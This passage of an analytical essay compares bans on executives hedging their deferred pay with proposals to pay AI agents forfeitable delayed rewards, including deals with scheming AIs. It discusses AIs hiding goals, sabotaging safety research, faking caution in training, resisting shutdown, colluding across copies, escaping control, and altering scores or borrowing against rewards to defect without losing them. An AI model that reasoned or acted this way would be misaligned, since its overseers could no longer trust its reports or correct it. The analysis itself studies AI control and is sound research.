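vS + (1 − v)S = S

on each share. She still gains and loses with the share price, but it no longer matters to her whether the company cancels the award. The table applies this to the 100,000 shares and the earlier collar, leaving out the cost of the insurance.

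| Final price and fate of the award | No protection | Collar | Insurance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20, keeps it | $2.0m | $4.5m | $2.0m | $4.5m |
| $20, forfeits it | nothing | $2.5m | $2.0m | $4.5m |
| $90, keeps it | $9.0m | $6.0m | $9.0m | $6.0m |
| $90, forfeits it | nothing | debt of $3.0m | $9.0m | $6.0m |

With both contracts, the executive has between $4.5m and $6.0m whatever happens to the company or to her award.

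An insurer has good reason to be wary of such a policy, because it can make the executive less careful. Suppose her award is worth $5.0m, and the company will cancel it with a probability of 2% if she is careful and 12% if she is not. She considers the effort of being careful worthwhile if it gains her at least $0.3m. Without insurance, being careful raises her expected pay by $0.5m, so she makes the effort. If she is fully insured, she receives $5.0m either way and stops being careful. The insurer should foresee this and charge at least 12% of $5.0m, or $0.6m.

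Few careful executives would pay $0.6m for the policy. Without it, effort and the expected loss together cost them only $0.4m, so the peace of mind would have to be worth another $0.2m. But an executive who has hidden serious misconduct, and thinks she has an even chance of being found out, would pay because the cover is worth $2.5m to her. An insurer can respond by excluding deliberate wrongdoing. The remaining cover is mostly for losses that are not the executive's fault, and it weakens her incentives less.

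A company's promise to compensate an executive for clawed-back pay is worse than outside insurance. If the company claws back $3m and then reimburses her, she still has the money and the shareholders have recovered nothing. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2022, listed American companies that correct their accounts must recover any bonuses the correction shows were too high, and may not indemnify executives for the loss. An executive may buy her own insurance, but the company may not pay or reimburse the premium.

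The American position has some justification, because the company must recover the excess even if the executive had no part in the error, so insurance often protects her from other people's mistakes. But a chief executive or finance chief has considerable influence over the accounts, and insurance makes errors in her favour less costly to her. The bank standards are stricter because they prohibit any insurance that undermines the purpose of deferred pay, whoever pays for it.

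### Private accounts and sector funds

Enforcing any of these bans depends on someone finding a hedging contract in a private account. An executive can buy exchange-traded puts through an ordinary broker, who has no particular reason to tell the executive's employer. Directors of listed Australian companies have to report dealings in their company's shares, but this requirement doesn't cover a finance chief who is not on the board.

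Under European guidelines, banks should at least get a signed declaration from staff that they won't hedge, spot-check the securities accounts staff hold with the bank, and require staff to report any accounts elsewhere. The spot checks will catch someone careless or badly informed. But a banker who means to cheat will use an outside account and not report it, so the reporting rule, like the declaration, depends on her honesty.

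A better approach is to regulate the other party to the hedge. A bank that sells an executive a collar must check who she is and whether she can pay, and it usually knows why she wants the contract. A law could forbid banks to sell hedges on a company's shares to its senior managers without the company's written consent. This would stop privately negotiated collars and swaps, but not small purchases of puts on an exchange.

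It would not stop proxy hedges either. An executive can bet against a fund that holds many companies in her industry, which looks like an ordinary investment even to someone who sees the account. The Australian regulations name only short positions in the shares that form part of her pay. Section 206J itself might cover the bet, since her award carries industry risk, but she could reply that she was only adjusting her other investments.

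A hedge against an index usually does less damage than a collar because it leaves the executive exposed to risks specific to her company. Banking is a partial exception. For example, a banker with $5.0m of unvested shares in her bank could hedge them with a $5.0m position that gains when a fund of bank shares falls.

| | Her bank's shares | The fund | Loss on her shares | Gain on the hedge | Net loss |
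|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud at her bank alone | fall 65% | falls 5% | $3.25m | $0.25m | $3.0m |
| Property crash that hits all banks | fall 65% | falls 60% | $3.25m | $3.0m | $0.25m |

She still has every reason to prevent a fraud. But if she has her bank join its competitors in risky property lending and a crash follows, the hedge covers almost all of her personal loss. This is the kind of risk the Financial Stability Board most wanted deferred pay to discourage, and the easiest to hedge without using the bank's own shares.

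A company could require its executives to get approval for every trade, including trades in funds. This is intrusive and, again, works only for accounts the company knows about. It seems reasonable for a few dozen people at a large bank, but applying it to thousands of employees would probably cost more than it was worth.

### Whether executives ask for more pay

An executive who is banned from hedging bears more risk and may want to be paid for it. Suppose she has $5m of other wealth and an award that will be worth either $2m or $8m, with equal chances. Suppose also that doubling her wealth matters equally to her however rich she is. The award is then worth about $4.5m to her, although its expected value is $5.0m. If she could have exchanged it for a certain $5.0m before the ban, the company would have to enlarge the award by about 11% to leave her as well off. The extra shares would cost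 the company about $0.54m on average.

Whether shareholders face this cost depends on how the board set the executive's pay. If the board assumed that she would bear the risk, her pay already compensates her for it, and if she hedges, she keeps that compensation without bearing the risk. A ban then costs shareholders nothing extra. If the board knew that she would hedge and paid her less because of it, her pay should rise under a ban. When Guerdon Associates wrote, few listed Australian companies explicitly forbade hedging, but that does not show whether the other boards took hedging into account when they set pay.

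The Australian ban offers a way to test this. Companies had been disclosing their hedging policies since 2007, so a researcher could compare pay growth after 2011 at companies that had already forbidden hedging with pay growth at those that had not. If executives demand compensation, pay should have risen faster at the companies that had not forbidden it. The same Act also required a vote on new board elections if at least a quarter of votes cast opposed the company's pay report two years running. That probably held pay down, but it applied to listed companies in both groups, so it should not bias the comparison.

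An extra 11% in pay is a substantial cost if the ban changes nothing else. But in the example from the first section, the collar led the executive to abandon an effort that would have raised the chance of a $90 share price, rather than a $20 one, by 25 percentage points. At a company with 10m shares, that effort would be worth $175m to shareholders, far more than the half a million dollars of extra pay. A ban is harder to justify for executives whose decisions hardly affect the share price. Their unvested shares mostly give them a reason to stay with the company, and hedging the share price doesn't remove that reason.

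## Proposals to pay AI agents delayed rewards they can lose

A company can influence an executive by threatening to cancel her pay because she wants it, but an AI agent may not want anything a company could cancel. Three recent proposals call for promising AI agents something of value, partly so that they have something to lose if they misbehave. AI researchers use the word "reward" for two things, and only one resembles an executive's deferred pay.

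### A training signal and a promised payment

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI models, a reward is a number. A developer might have a model attempt a programming task a hundred times, score each attempt 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't, and then adjust the model to produce more attempts like the successful ones. A low score changes the model but takes nothing away from it. The model never holds these scores, so it cannot spend or forfeit them, and they cannot vest as deferred pay does.

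A promised payment resembles unvested shares more closely than a training signal does. A company could set aside money or computing time for an agent, release it after three years of good conduct, and cancel it if the agent sabotaged its work before then. An agent with goals might care about the payment because it would help the agent pursue those goals. But unlike a training signal, the promise works only if the agent knows about it, believes it and wants the payment.

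Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes a training method in which the developer offers an AI a choice between gambles, such as $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. A training signal reinforces choices that show the desired attitude to risk. The AI then receives whatever its choice paid and may spend it within safety limits.

Forethought prefers paying the AI in real money rather than in points that the developer controls, because money helps with almost any goal. Points would be cheaper, but an AI that learned to want them might also want something else, such as paperclips, and rebel to get it. Forethought conjectures that an AI trained to be cautious with money would become cautious about whatever the money could buy.

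### What an AI would stand to lose

Forethought proposes that a company pay its AI something like a salary. The AI could spend its wage as it liked, subject to some vetting, and would lose all future pay if it tried to escape human control and failed. For work that is hard to judge, such as safety research, the company could pay a lump sum years later, once it could tell whether the work was good.

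Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, published in 2025, proposes something closer to a deferred award. A schemer is an AI that hides its own goals while pretending to cooperate. The deals are for early schemers, which have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. The AI could admit that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research or point out security holes. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation that earmarks it for that AI's interests.

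The AI could spend some of the money once the company had partly confirmed that the AI was keeping its side of the deal. Most of it would stay invested in escrow until society had stabilised after the arrival of more powerful AI. Investigators could then use better tools to find out whether the AI had cheated. Until then, as with unvested shares, the investments could lose value and the award could be cancelled. Redwood Research adds that the deal gives the AI a stake in a future that humans control. If a later AI took over, the fund would presumably be worthless, so the early AI would have a reason to help prevent a takeover.

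Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes rewards that affect an agent's own continuing work. Su considers personal assistants that serve one owner for months. As an agent's verified successes accumulate, its reputation score rises and its permissions widen, from reading files to eventually spending money, which still needs the owner's approval each time. The agent also receives a computing budget, part of which is held in a "tenure reserve". The owner's software releases this reserve only after a minimum number of reviews, much as shares vest after a minimum period of service. If the owner resets the agent, it loses its memory and tenure.

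### When the threat of forfeiture works

An agent that could gain by breaking the rules has to weigh the gain against what it might lose. Let G be the gain, P the value of the payment at stake, and q the chance that the company detects the breach and cancels the payment. An agent that doesn't mind risk complies if

q × P > G.

Suppose a fund holds $10,000 for an agent, which thinks there is a 50% chance that the company will pay. The payment is then worth $5,000 to the agent (P). If the chance of detection (q) is 20%, the threat of forfeiture deters breaches worth up to $1,000 to the agent. Doubling either the chance of detection or the agent's trust in the company would raise this to $2,000. If the chance of detection stays at 20% but the company also mistakenly cancels the payments of 5% of honest agents, a breach raises the risk of forfeiture by only 15 percentage points, and the threat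 deters breaches worth up to $750.

Su gives a similar condition for when an agent will work hard. The owner verifies a fraction s of successes and pays a bonus w for each one verified. Hard work raises the chance of success by Δp and costs the agent an extra Δc. The agent works hard when the extra bonus it can expect is at least as large as the extra cost, or w × s × Δp ≥ Δc.

Delaying payment can increase q, because it gives investigators more time and better tools. Inderst and Opp gave the same reason for deferring executive pay. In both cases, the payer must promise more money to make up for the wait. Forethought calculates that if an AI discounts future money at 10% a year, it values about $633 paid in five years the same as $394 today. Redwood Research accepts that an AI that strongly prefers having resources now would not want money in escrow.

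### The theorem on discounting

If the bonus alone is too small to make hard work worthwhile, the prospect of future bonuses may make up the difference. Su measures how much the agent values future pay with a discount factor δ, the present value to the agent of a dollar in the next period. δ is zero for an agent that the owner resets after every task and higher for one that keeps its memory and tenure.

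Let H be what the agent gains in a period of hard work, after subtracting the cost of the effort, and let L be what it gains if it slacks. The theorem concerns a contract in which the owner stops all bonuses for good after a verified failure. It states that the agent works hard if

δ ≥ (L − H) / L.

Suppose the owner verifies half of all results and pays $20 for each success it verifies. Hard work succeeds 90% of the time and costs the agent the equivalent of $5. Slacking succeeds 60% of the time and costs $1. Hard work then nets the agent $9 − $5 = $4 a period, and slacking nets it $6 − $1 = $5. According to the theorem, the agent still works hard if δ is at least 0.2.

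But the theorem makes tenure look like a stronger incentive than it is, because the proof assumes that a single period of slacking always ends the bonuses and that hard work never does. Under the contract, only a verified failure ends them, and the owner cannot see effort. A slacking agent fails 40% of the time and the owner verifies half of those failures, so the agent has a 20% chance of losing its bonuses. A hard-working agent also fails sometimes, and has a 5% chance of losing them. Only the extra 15 percentage points of risk deter the agent from slacking. With these probabilities, δ has to be at least about 0.65.

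Su also claims that no bonus is large enough to sustain hard work when the agent has no future and verification is imperfect. The theorem's formula contradicts this. In the example, a $27 bonus would make hard work worthwhile even for an agent the owner resets after every task.

### What the elasticity measures

To find out which rewards matter, Su defines an elasticity for each one. The elasticity is the percentage change in the owner's return on investment divided by the percentage change in the reward, with everything else held constant. The return is the value of the agent's successful work divided by the cost of the computing, delays and checks it required. The table gives three results from a simulation.

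| What changed | Size of change | Change in the owner's return | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | −73% | −74.6% | 1.03 |
| Bonus | +50% | +1.7% | 0.04 |
| Weight of the future | +50% | −0.8% | −0.01 |

The last two elasticities are indistinguishable from zero. The large effect of permissions doesn't show that they motivated the agent, since an agent without permission to send email cannot finish a task that requires it. The measure therefore mixes what an agent is willing to do with what it is able to do. Su also wrote the equations that made up the simulated agent, including its response to incentives.

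Removing tenure changed the return by only 0.1%. Su explains that the simulated bonuses were already large enough without it. Su also says that testing the theorem would require a case with weak verification and a small bonus, which has not yet been run.

Su also tested two real language models, which made 240 attempts at 60 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings. In half of the attempts, the prompt told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. The smaller model succeeded in 90% of attempts without this message and 87% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Sending the more valuable tasks to a larger model and allowing a second attempt after a failure raised the success rate to 100%, at almost five times the cost.

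Neither model received any payment, so the experiment tested only the effect of messages about a bonus. There was also little room for improvement, because without such a message the smaller model failed only on the 15 scheduling tasks.

### Small payments and very large goals

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, values each one equally, and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing all the resources in the universe. Even if it were certain to be paid, the company would have to offer it more than half the universe. Forethought therefore proposes training AIs to be averse to risk, so that extra money quickly loses its value to them. Its suggested measure of the value of wealth w is

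u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a higher α means more aversion to risk. With α at 0.01 and w in dollars, an AI with $400 already has about 98% of the satisfaction it could get from owning everything. If the AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability r and the company would pay with probability t, the smallest payment that keeps it loyal is (1/α) × ln(t/(t − r)). An AI that is neutral towards risk needs a fraction r/t of the universe.

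| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Chance that the company pays | Risk-averse AI needs about | Risk-neutral AI needs about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% of the universe |
| 50% | 90% | $81 | 56% of the universe |
| 10% | 51% | $22 | 20% of the universe |
| 60% | 51% | no sum is enough | no sum is enough |

Forethought works out the first case and notes that $394 today is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. It recommends paying tens or even thousands of times more, in case the AI is less cautious or less trusting than the company thinks. As the last row shows, payment cannot restrain an AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid, so Forethought hopes to make deals with weaker AIs that could help align the stronger ones.

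Redwood Research's proposal relies on timing rather than on the AI being risk-averse. A risk-neutral AI that has a 1% chance of taking over, and thinks the company is 50% likely to keep its promise, would help in return for a little over 2% of the universe. That is still an enormous share, but humanity might gain more than that if the AI's help prevented its successor from taking over.

Risk aversion has drawbacks too. It gives an AI a stronger reason to insure itself against losing its pay, and it makes the AI cheap for outsiders to bribe. Forethought points out that if an AI sees a 51% chance that a promise of $394 will be kept, an outsider it trusts no more than 50% could not outbid that promise even by offering the whole universe. But by the same formula, an outsider it trusts 60% would need to offer only about $180.

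The training has some experimental support. Forethought reports that in initial 2026 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, language models that had learned risk aversion at low stakes largely, though imperfectly, kept it at astronomically high ones. Nobody could pay out such stakes, so those choices were presumably hypothetical. Forethought also cites a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which training on just 32 examples taught GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose cautiously between gambles.

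These experiments make it plausible that developers can train models to choose cautiously. The claim that a cautious model would turn down a real chance to escape human control is supported by argument rather than experiments. Forethought concedes that an AI that already had ambitious hidden goals might fake caution during training and rebel afterwards.

### Whether an AI should care about pay

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that pay is the right tool. Performance pay works on people because they are self-interested, and AI agents arguably are not. A developer might be able to instil self-interest, but an agent that cared about its own money would have a reason to put that money ahead of its user's interests, which is the conflict of interest that performance pay is supposed to solve.

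Forethought replies that an AI doesn't have to value money for its own sake. More resources make almost any goal easier to achieve, and many training tasks require an AI to acquire some, so it may develop a drive to acquire them anyway. Forethought agrees that an AI without this drive would plausibly be better, but thinks training one may be extremely difficult. On this view, developers should shape the drive because they may be unable to prevent it.

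The reply is convincing for an AI that already has its own goals, but much less so for one that just follows instructions. Paying an AI that just follows instructions gains nothing, and training it to respond to pay could create a problem it didn't have. The answer to Kolt therefore depends on how likely developers are to produce misaligned AIs by accident. A company may not know which kind of AI it has, and it can find out more safely by offering the AI money without training it to want any.

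The objection is stronger against rewards that depend on the agent's survival. Su acknowledges that if continued operation is valuable to an agent, the agent loses something when it is shut down and might learn to resist. Limited permissions and easy resets are meant to contain this risk, but they don't remove the motive. Money in a foundation is better in this respect, because it can still serve an AI's goals after the company shuts the AI down.

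Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem, since many agents fail because they cannot do the task. A customer service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case needs better training, not a bonus. The experiment with real models supports this. Mentioning a bonus did not improve results on the scheduling tasks, while using a larger model and allowing a second attempt solved them all. But Kolt was writing in early 2025, just after OpenAI had released its first agent, and lack of ability should explain fewer failures as agents become more capable. Redwood Research also has a different case in mind, an AI that deliberately sabotages safety research, where the problem is motivation.

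### Why an AI might not believe the promise

An executive can sue to enforce her contract, but an AI cannot because it is not a legal person. The company that makes the promise also controls nearly everything the AI sees, so it could show the AI a forged contract or a forged record of payments to earlier AIs. Forethought expects developers and users to make fake offers, which will give AIs good reason to doubt the real ones. Su's experiment included a small example of a fake offer, a prompt that mentioned a bonus nobody was going to pay.

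Negotiation is also riskier for the AI than for the company. If an AI admits it is misaligned and the talks then fail, the company keeps this information, while the AI by default forgets the talks. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to promise compensation for the admission itself.

The foundation is meant to help with enforcement. The AI would have to trust the trustees more than the company, and their only job would be to look after the AI's interests. Redwood Research accepts that binding the trustees legally might be hard, so it would also select people who believed in the task. It suggests that companies adopt a rule never to lie to an AI when a prompt contains a special marker that only they can produce.

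The AI also has to remember the deal when it is working on something else. Redwood Research thinks the best way to achieve this is probably to train the AI on documents that describe the deal. But researchers also use training documents to teach AIs false facts, and an AI that knew this would have reason to doubt what it had learned.

Some people argue that this is less of a problem, because a company that can easily deceive an AI can control it without a deal, and an AI that is hard to deceive will recognise an honest offer. But Redwood Research points out that a company might deceive an early AI well enough to stop it from attacking, yet still get no help from it against a more dangerous successor.

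Forethought is more optimistic that AIs would believe such promises, because a capable AI should be good at recognising when a company really will pay. Public records are hard to fake, and regular payments would build up a track record. This helps most with risk-averse AIs, since the company could repeatedly pay sums as large as the one it is promising. A risk-neutral AI would need a far larger promise, and years of small payments are weak evidence that a company would pay a fortune once it already had everything it wanted from the AI.

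## How an AI agent could protect itself from losing a delayed reward

A collar would be of little use to an AI agent that might lose a promised payment, because the proposals mostly offer money or computing time, which don't rise and fall with a share price. The agent's main risk is that the company cancels the reward, so it would need a contract that leaves it with money even if that happens.

To hedge a delayed reward, an agent would need its own claim to that reward, someone willing to take the other side of the trade, a way to make promises binding, and a goal that the money would serve. In late 2026 some agents can hold money and at least one has reportedly borrowed it, but they cannot make contracts in their own name, and it is unclear whether any of them has such a goal. No study seems to have tested whether AI agents hedge.

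### What agents can own and borrow

Most agents that can pay for things spend somebody else's money. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent choose goods and pay for them. The user must approve every purchase, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). Ant International, a payments company, has introduced an account that agents can use within set permissions. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes it as a business account, so the money presumably belongs to the business. The trade-press article *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, September 2026) argues against assuming that agents need money of their own.

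The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase gives agents more freedom through wallets, announced in February 2026, that let them spend, earn and trade. Users can cap what an agent spends in one session, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. All this is still on a small scale, and Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that agents make few consumer card payments.

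Having a wallet also does not give an agent a delayed reward to protect. Su observes that in current personal agents, such as Meta's Muse, the user sets the permissions and buys the subscription, and the agent neither earns nor loses anything based on how it behaves.

Lenders to AI agents have begun to appear. In April 2026 Bank of Bots, an American start-up, announced what it called the world's first loan to an AI agent. The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents* reports that the agent applied for the loan, signed it with its own cryptographic key and received digital dollars in a wallet it controlled. Its human operator passed the identity check but took no part in the signing. In August Natural, which builds payment systems for agents, announced a $100m credit facility to finance their payments. Both accounts come from companies that sell these services.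 The Bank of Bots loan shows that an agent might find a lender, but it was not a hedge, because it relied on the agent's past transactions and not on a reward the agent might forfeit.

### Contracts that nobody can enforce

*The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that an AI agent is not a legal person, so it needs a person or company to sponsor it before it can use ordinary financial services or enter a binding agreement.

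Hunton's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) describes American banks writing the same assumption into their terms. Wells Fargo treats any transaction an agent starts as one the customer authorised. From January 2027, JPMorgan Chase will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own, although it refuses to let outside agents log in to accounts. If an agent took out a loan under such terms, the customer would owe the money.

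Agents are also unreliable at keeping promises voluntarily. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) finds that agents built on language models break contracts when it is convenient. Instructions forbidding this made breaches less common but often substantially reduced what the parties gained from the contract.

These problems affect some hedges more than others. A collar could leave the agent owing money years later, and no bank could make it pay. With an insurance policy, the agent would pay the premium first and then depend on an insurer it could not sue, much as it already depends on the company. A loan suits the agent better because it receives the cash at once. If the company agrees to send the reward directly to the lender, the lender does not have to trust the agent to repay.

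The loan protects the agent only if it is without recourse. For an agent with no other assets, any loan is effectively without recourse unless a person guarantees the debt.

Some legal reforms would remove these obstacles. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) discusses giving agents legal personhood, which would require them to own assets that a court could seize. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that agents could be required to hold registered capital or insurance against the damage they might cause. Such rules would make it easier to hold agents responsible, but also easier for an agent to borrow against a reward or insure it.

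### Whether an agent has a use for the money

*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that economists can reasonably treat an AI agent as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of the task, but acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it. The distinction matters for hedging because, if the provider keeps the payment, the provider is the one that would lose money. It could hedge that risk as any company does, whatever the agent's own goals.

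An agent might need money even if it doesn't care about wealth. The Paypers notes that an agent stops working when its prepaid wallet is empty, even if it has profitable tasks waiting. An agent that only wanted to finish those tasks might borrow against next year's reward. This would weaken the company's threat to withhold the reward, even though the agent had not planned to misbehave.

Research on incentives has not settled this question. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that models respond to contracts, to what others can observe and to the social setting, but it does not cover hedging. Researchers could offer an agent a real delayed payment, let it borrow against the payment in some trials but not others, and compare how often it broke the rules in each case.

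### A loan of 60 against a payment of 100

In an invented example, a company promises an agent a payment of 100. The agent can comply, or it can defect for a gain of 30, with a 50% chance that the company finds out and cancels the payment. Complying yields 100, while defecting yields 30 + 50 = 80 on average, so the agent complies.

Now suppose a lender expects the agent to comply and lends it 60, repayable only from the 100. If the agent complies, it keeps the 60 and later receives the remaining 40, for a total of 100. If it defects, it keeps the 60, gains 30 and has a 50% chance of receiving the remaining 40, for an average total of 110. So it defects, and the lender gets back only 30 on average.

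| Loan | Agent complies | Agent defects | Lender's average repayment if the agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 80 | – |
| 20 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 40 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 60 | 100 | 110 | 30 |

The loan leaves the agent with less to lose. If P is the payment, q the chance of losing it after a defection, G the gain from defecting and A the loan, the agent complies as long as

q × (P − A) ≥ G.

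With these numbers, A can be at most 40. A lender who foresees this will not lend more than 40, and the incentive survives. (At exactly 40 the agent is indifferent, so a cautious lender would stop a little lower.)

The lender could instead charge for the risk, for example by advancing 30 in return for a repayment of 60. But a patient agent would refuse this loan, because if it borrowed and defected it would end up with 80 on average, less than the 100 it gets by complying without a loan.

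The limit of 40 works only if the lender knows about all the agent's debts. If two lenders each advance 40 and neither knows about the other, the agent owes 80 and has only 20 left to lose. Defecting then yields 120. Secret swaps can destroy an executive's incentive in a similar way.

### Why a bank can hedge shares without watching the executive

A bank that sells an executive a collar has a much easier task, because it can offset the risk by selling borrowed shares. If the share price then falls because she manages badly, the bank's gain on those shares roughly covers what it owes her. The bank therefore does not need to watch her work or predict whether she will be careful.

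The agent's lender has no such market, because nobody trades a security that gains value when a particular agent loses its reward. The lender has to bear the risk itself, so it needs to know how the agent will behave, what the agent could gain by defecting and how likely the company is to notice. The company knows most of this better than any outsider. Bank of Bots uses a credit score that reflects an agent's transactions and past repayments, which would be little help in judging whether the agent was likely to sabotage its work.

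Insurers and lenders usually manage risks they cannot sell by spreading them over many customers. That may not work with AI agents, because copies of the same model could all defect in the same circumstances. A lender with loans to a thousand copies might then see them all default at once.

The agent also has reason to be suspicious. Forethought points out that an apparent offer from an outsider may be a test, or that the company may be monitoring the conversation. The agent could therefore lose its reward by asking to borrow against it.

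The lack of a market therefore does more to protect the company's threat to cancel the reward than it does to protect an executive's incentives. This protection would be weaker if the reward were invested in shares, because a bank could then hedge the share price for the agent in the ordinary way, but the agent would still lose the whole reward if the company cancelled it.

### Copies and successors with the same goal

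An agent may not need a lender if other agents pursue the same goal. A developer can run many instances of one model at once, and nobody knows whether they would care about one another's pay. According to Forethought, if each instance values another's pay as much as its own, a single wage could keep all of them loyal. If they don't care about one another, the developer has to pay every instance. Forethought recommends paying them all, so that each has a reason to cooperate in either case.

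A shared goal does not by itself weaken the threat of forfeiture. Suppose ten copies each expect a payment of 100 and would spend it on the same goal. If one defects for a gain of 30, that goal loses 50 on average. The loss matters less if the goal needs little money and the other copies already have plenty. Forethought's preferred kind of risk aversion avoids this problem, because an AI trained that way makes the same choices however rich it is.

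The threat of cancelling a payment fails if all ten copies share the gain from a breach but only one can lose its payment. If the breach were worth 30 to each copy, together they would gain 300 and lose 50. The company could respond by cancelling all ten payments whenever it caught one copy, which would raise the expected loss to 500.

Collective punishment can weaken deterrence if the copies don't care about one another. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of defecting, and the company catches half of those that do. An honest copy then has about a 20% chance of losing its payment because at least one of the other nine was caught. Its payment is worth only about 80 to it, so the threat of losing it deters breaches worth up to 40 instead of 50.

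Threatening to stop an agent's future pay is a weak deterrent if the company would replace the agent with a copy that has the same goal. The copy would collect the wages that the first agent would have earned, so their shared goal would lose almost nothing. An accumulated award is a better deterrent because it is lost once the company cancels it, whoever does the work afterwards. To deter an agent through future wages alone, the company would have to stop paying every copy of the model, and perhaps later versions that share its goals.

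### Agents that will not be there for the payment

A delayed reward also does little to deter an agent that places almost no value on the future. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that owners typically create language-model agents for one task and then discard them, so penalties aimed at an individual agent do not apply. Such an agent is like an executive who has already decided to leave before her shares vest.

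A long-lived agent might protect its delayed reward by passing the forbidden part of a task to a temporary agent that has no reward to lose. To prevent this, the company would have to make the first agent's reward depend on what its helpers do, much as it might hold a manager responsible for her staff.

Even agents that will still be running when a delayed reward arrives may not weigh such rewards consistently. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked language models to choose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger one later, with later sums of about $25, $55 or $85 in one part of the test. People are expected to choose the later sum more often as the extra money grows and less often as the wait gets longer. Most models did not follow this pattern.

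The wording of a prompt can also change whether a model prefers immediate or delayed rewards. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) found that DeepSeek-reasoner leaned towards immediate rewards in a crisis scenario and towards delayed ones when the prompt asked for a long-term view. The sums were presumably hypothetical, and newer models may behave differently. But if prompts have similar effects when the rewards are real, a company cannot assume that the risk of losing a payment due in three years will deter an agent equally in every task.

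An agent's impatience also makes even a careful lender more dangerous. Suppose the agent in the lending example values a later dollar at 70 cents. Without a loan, complying is worth 70 to it and defecting is worth 30 + 35 = 65, so it complies. A patient lender who expects it to defect could advance 50 in return for the entire payment of 100 and break even, because the lender would collect the payment half the time. The agent would take the 50, defect for another 30 and have 80 immediately. A loan small enough to keep it complying would be worth only about 74 to it.

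A lender who foresees defection therefore protects the incentive only if the agent is patient enough. With these numbers, the agent must value a later dollar at 75 cents or more, compared with 60 cents if there were no lender.

### Changing the measure instead of the reward

An agent could also defect and keep its reward by altering the records or scores that determine whether the reward is paid. If this cut the chance of losing the reward from 50% to 20%, defecting would yield 30 + 80 = 110, the same as with the loan of 60.

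An agent that alters the measure makes the company give a reward it should have cancelled, which is closer to an executive falsifying the accounts to earn her bonus than to one borrowing against her shares. A loan moves the loss to a lender and leaves the company's information accurate. Su cites evidence from commercial AI development that models which learn to exploit flaws in how they are scored can go on to misbehave more widely. Rules about borrowing or insurance would not stop an agent from altering the measure, so the company needs checks that the agent cannot influence.

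### What pay law offers

Companies usually forbid executives to transfer or pledge unvested shares. The same rule could apply to an AI agent's reward, and it might work better for agents. If the company refuses to pay anyone except the agent, a lender has only the agent's promise to repay, which no court will enforce. Few lenders would accept that, because current agents readily break contracts.

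The rule could fail if the agent controls the money after the company releases it. An agent with its own wallet might be able to set it up in advance to forward the payment to the lender. Trustees who spend the money for the agent could refuse to repay such loans. But Forethought wants payments to be as flexible as safety allows. Each restriction makes the reward harder to borrow against and may make the agent less interested in earning it.

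Disclosure looks easier for AI agents than for executives, at least when the company runs the agent on its own computers. The company can then record the agent's every message and payment, whereas a board cannot see into an executive's private accounts. An agent on a customer's computer is harder to track. Hunton warns that when an agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank cannot tell the agent from the customer and has no separate record of what the agent did. According to Mint, some bank executives think identifying and blocking agents may be impossible.

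A public register of claims on agents' rewards would help lenders as well as companies, since it would stop an agent from borrowing against the same payment twice. But a register needs a way to identify each agent. *An Economy of AI Agents* says that AI agents still lack the legal identity and registration systems that credit rating agencies depend on.

A ban on hedging works only as well as it is enforced, and enforcement was already weak for executives. A fine does not deter an agent that has no assets, and the threat of cancelling the reward deters an agent less once it has borrowed against that reward. In the example, an agent with a loan of 60 has only 40 left to lose.

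The better approach is to make the transaction impossible. An owner can deny an agent access to lenders, require approval for every contract it signs, or have software stop it when it exceeds its limits. The law could also forbid lenders from accepting agents' rewards as collateral. Banks have already refused to deal with outside agents, though mainly because of security and the risk of losing deposits.

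A remedy that has worked on people may still not work on AI agents. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied an option contract meant to protect a party that invests first from a partner who might then demand better terms. The contract had encouraged investment in an experiment with people, but it did not protect investment between two AI agents. The agents played a one-off game with no real money, so the result does not show that rules from pay law would fail too. But companies should test such rules on agents before relying on them.

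### When the agent doubts the promise

An agent with no plan to misbehave might still seek protection because it expects the company to break its promise to pay. Suppose the agent thinks there is only a 50% chance that it will be paid even if it complies. Complying is then worth 50 to it and defecting is worth 30 + 25 = 55, so its doubts alone are enough to make it defect.

Insurance that covered only the risk of the company not paying would strengthen the agent's incentive to comply. If an insurer promised the agent 100 whenever the company failed to pay without having caught it breaking the rules, complying would again be worth 100 and defecting 80, before the cost of the insurance. The agent would have to trust the insurer more than the company. Someone independent would also have to decide whether the agent had broken the rules, because otherwise the company could avoid paying by falsely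 accusing it.

A total ban on hedging would rule out this useful contract along with the harmful ones. A loan addresses the agent's doubts less well because it pays out in advance, whether the company or the agent later breaks its promise. Still, a request for a loan may be evidence that the agent does not believe the company, and does not necessarily mean that the agent plans to defect.

The company can deal with these doubts itself. If it pays part of the reward early, the agent has less to lose, just as with a loan. If it instead hands the full amount to independent trustees, and the agent's confidence that it will be paid rises from 50% to 90%, complying is worth 90 and defecting is worth 75.
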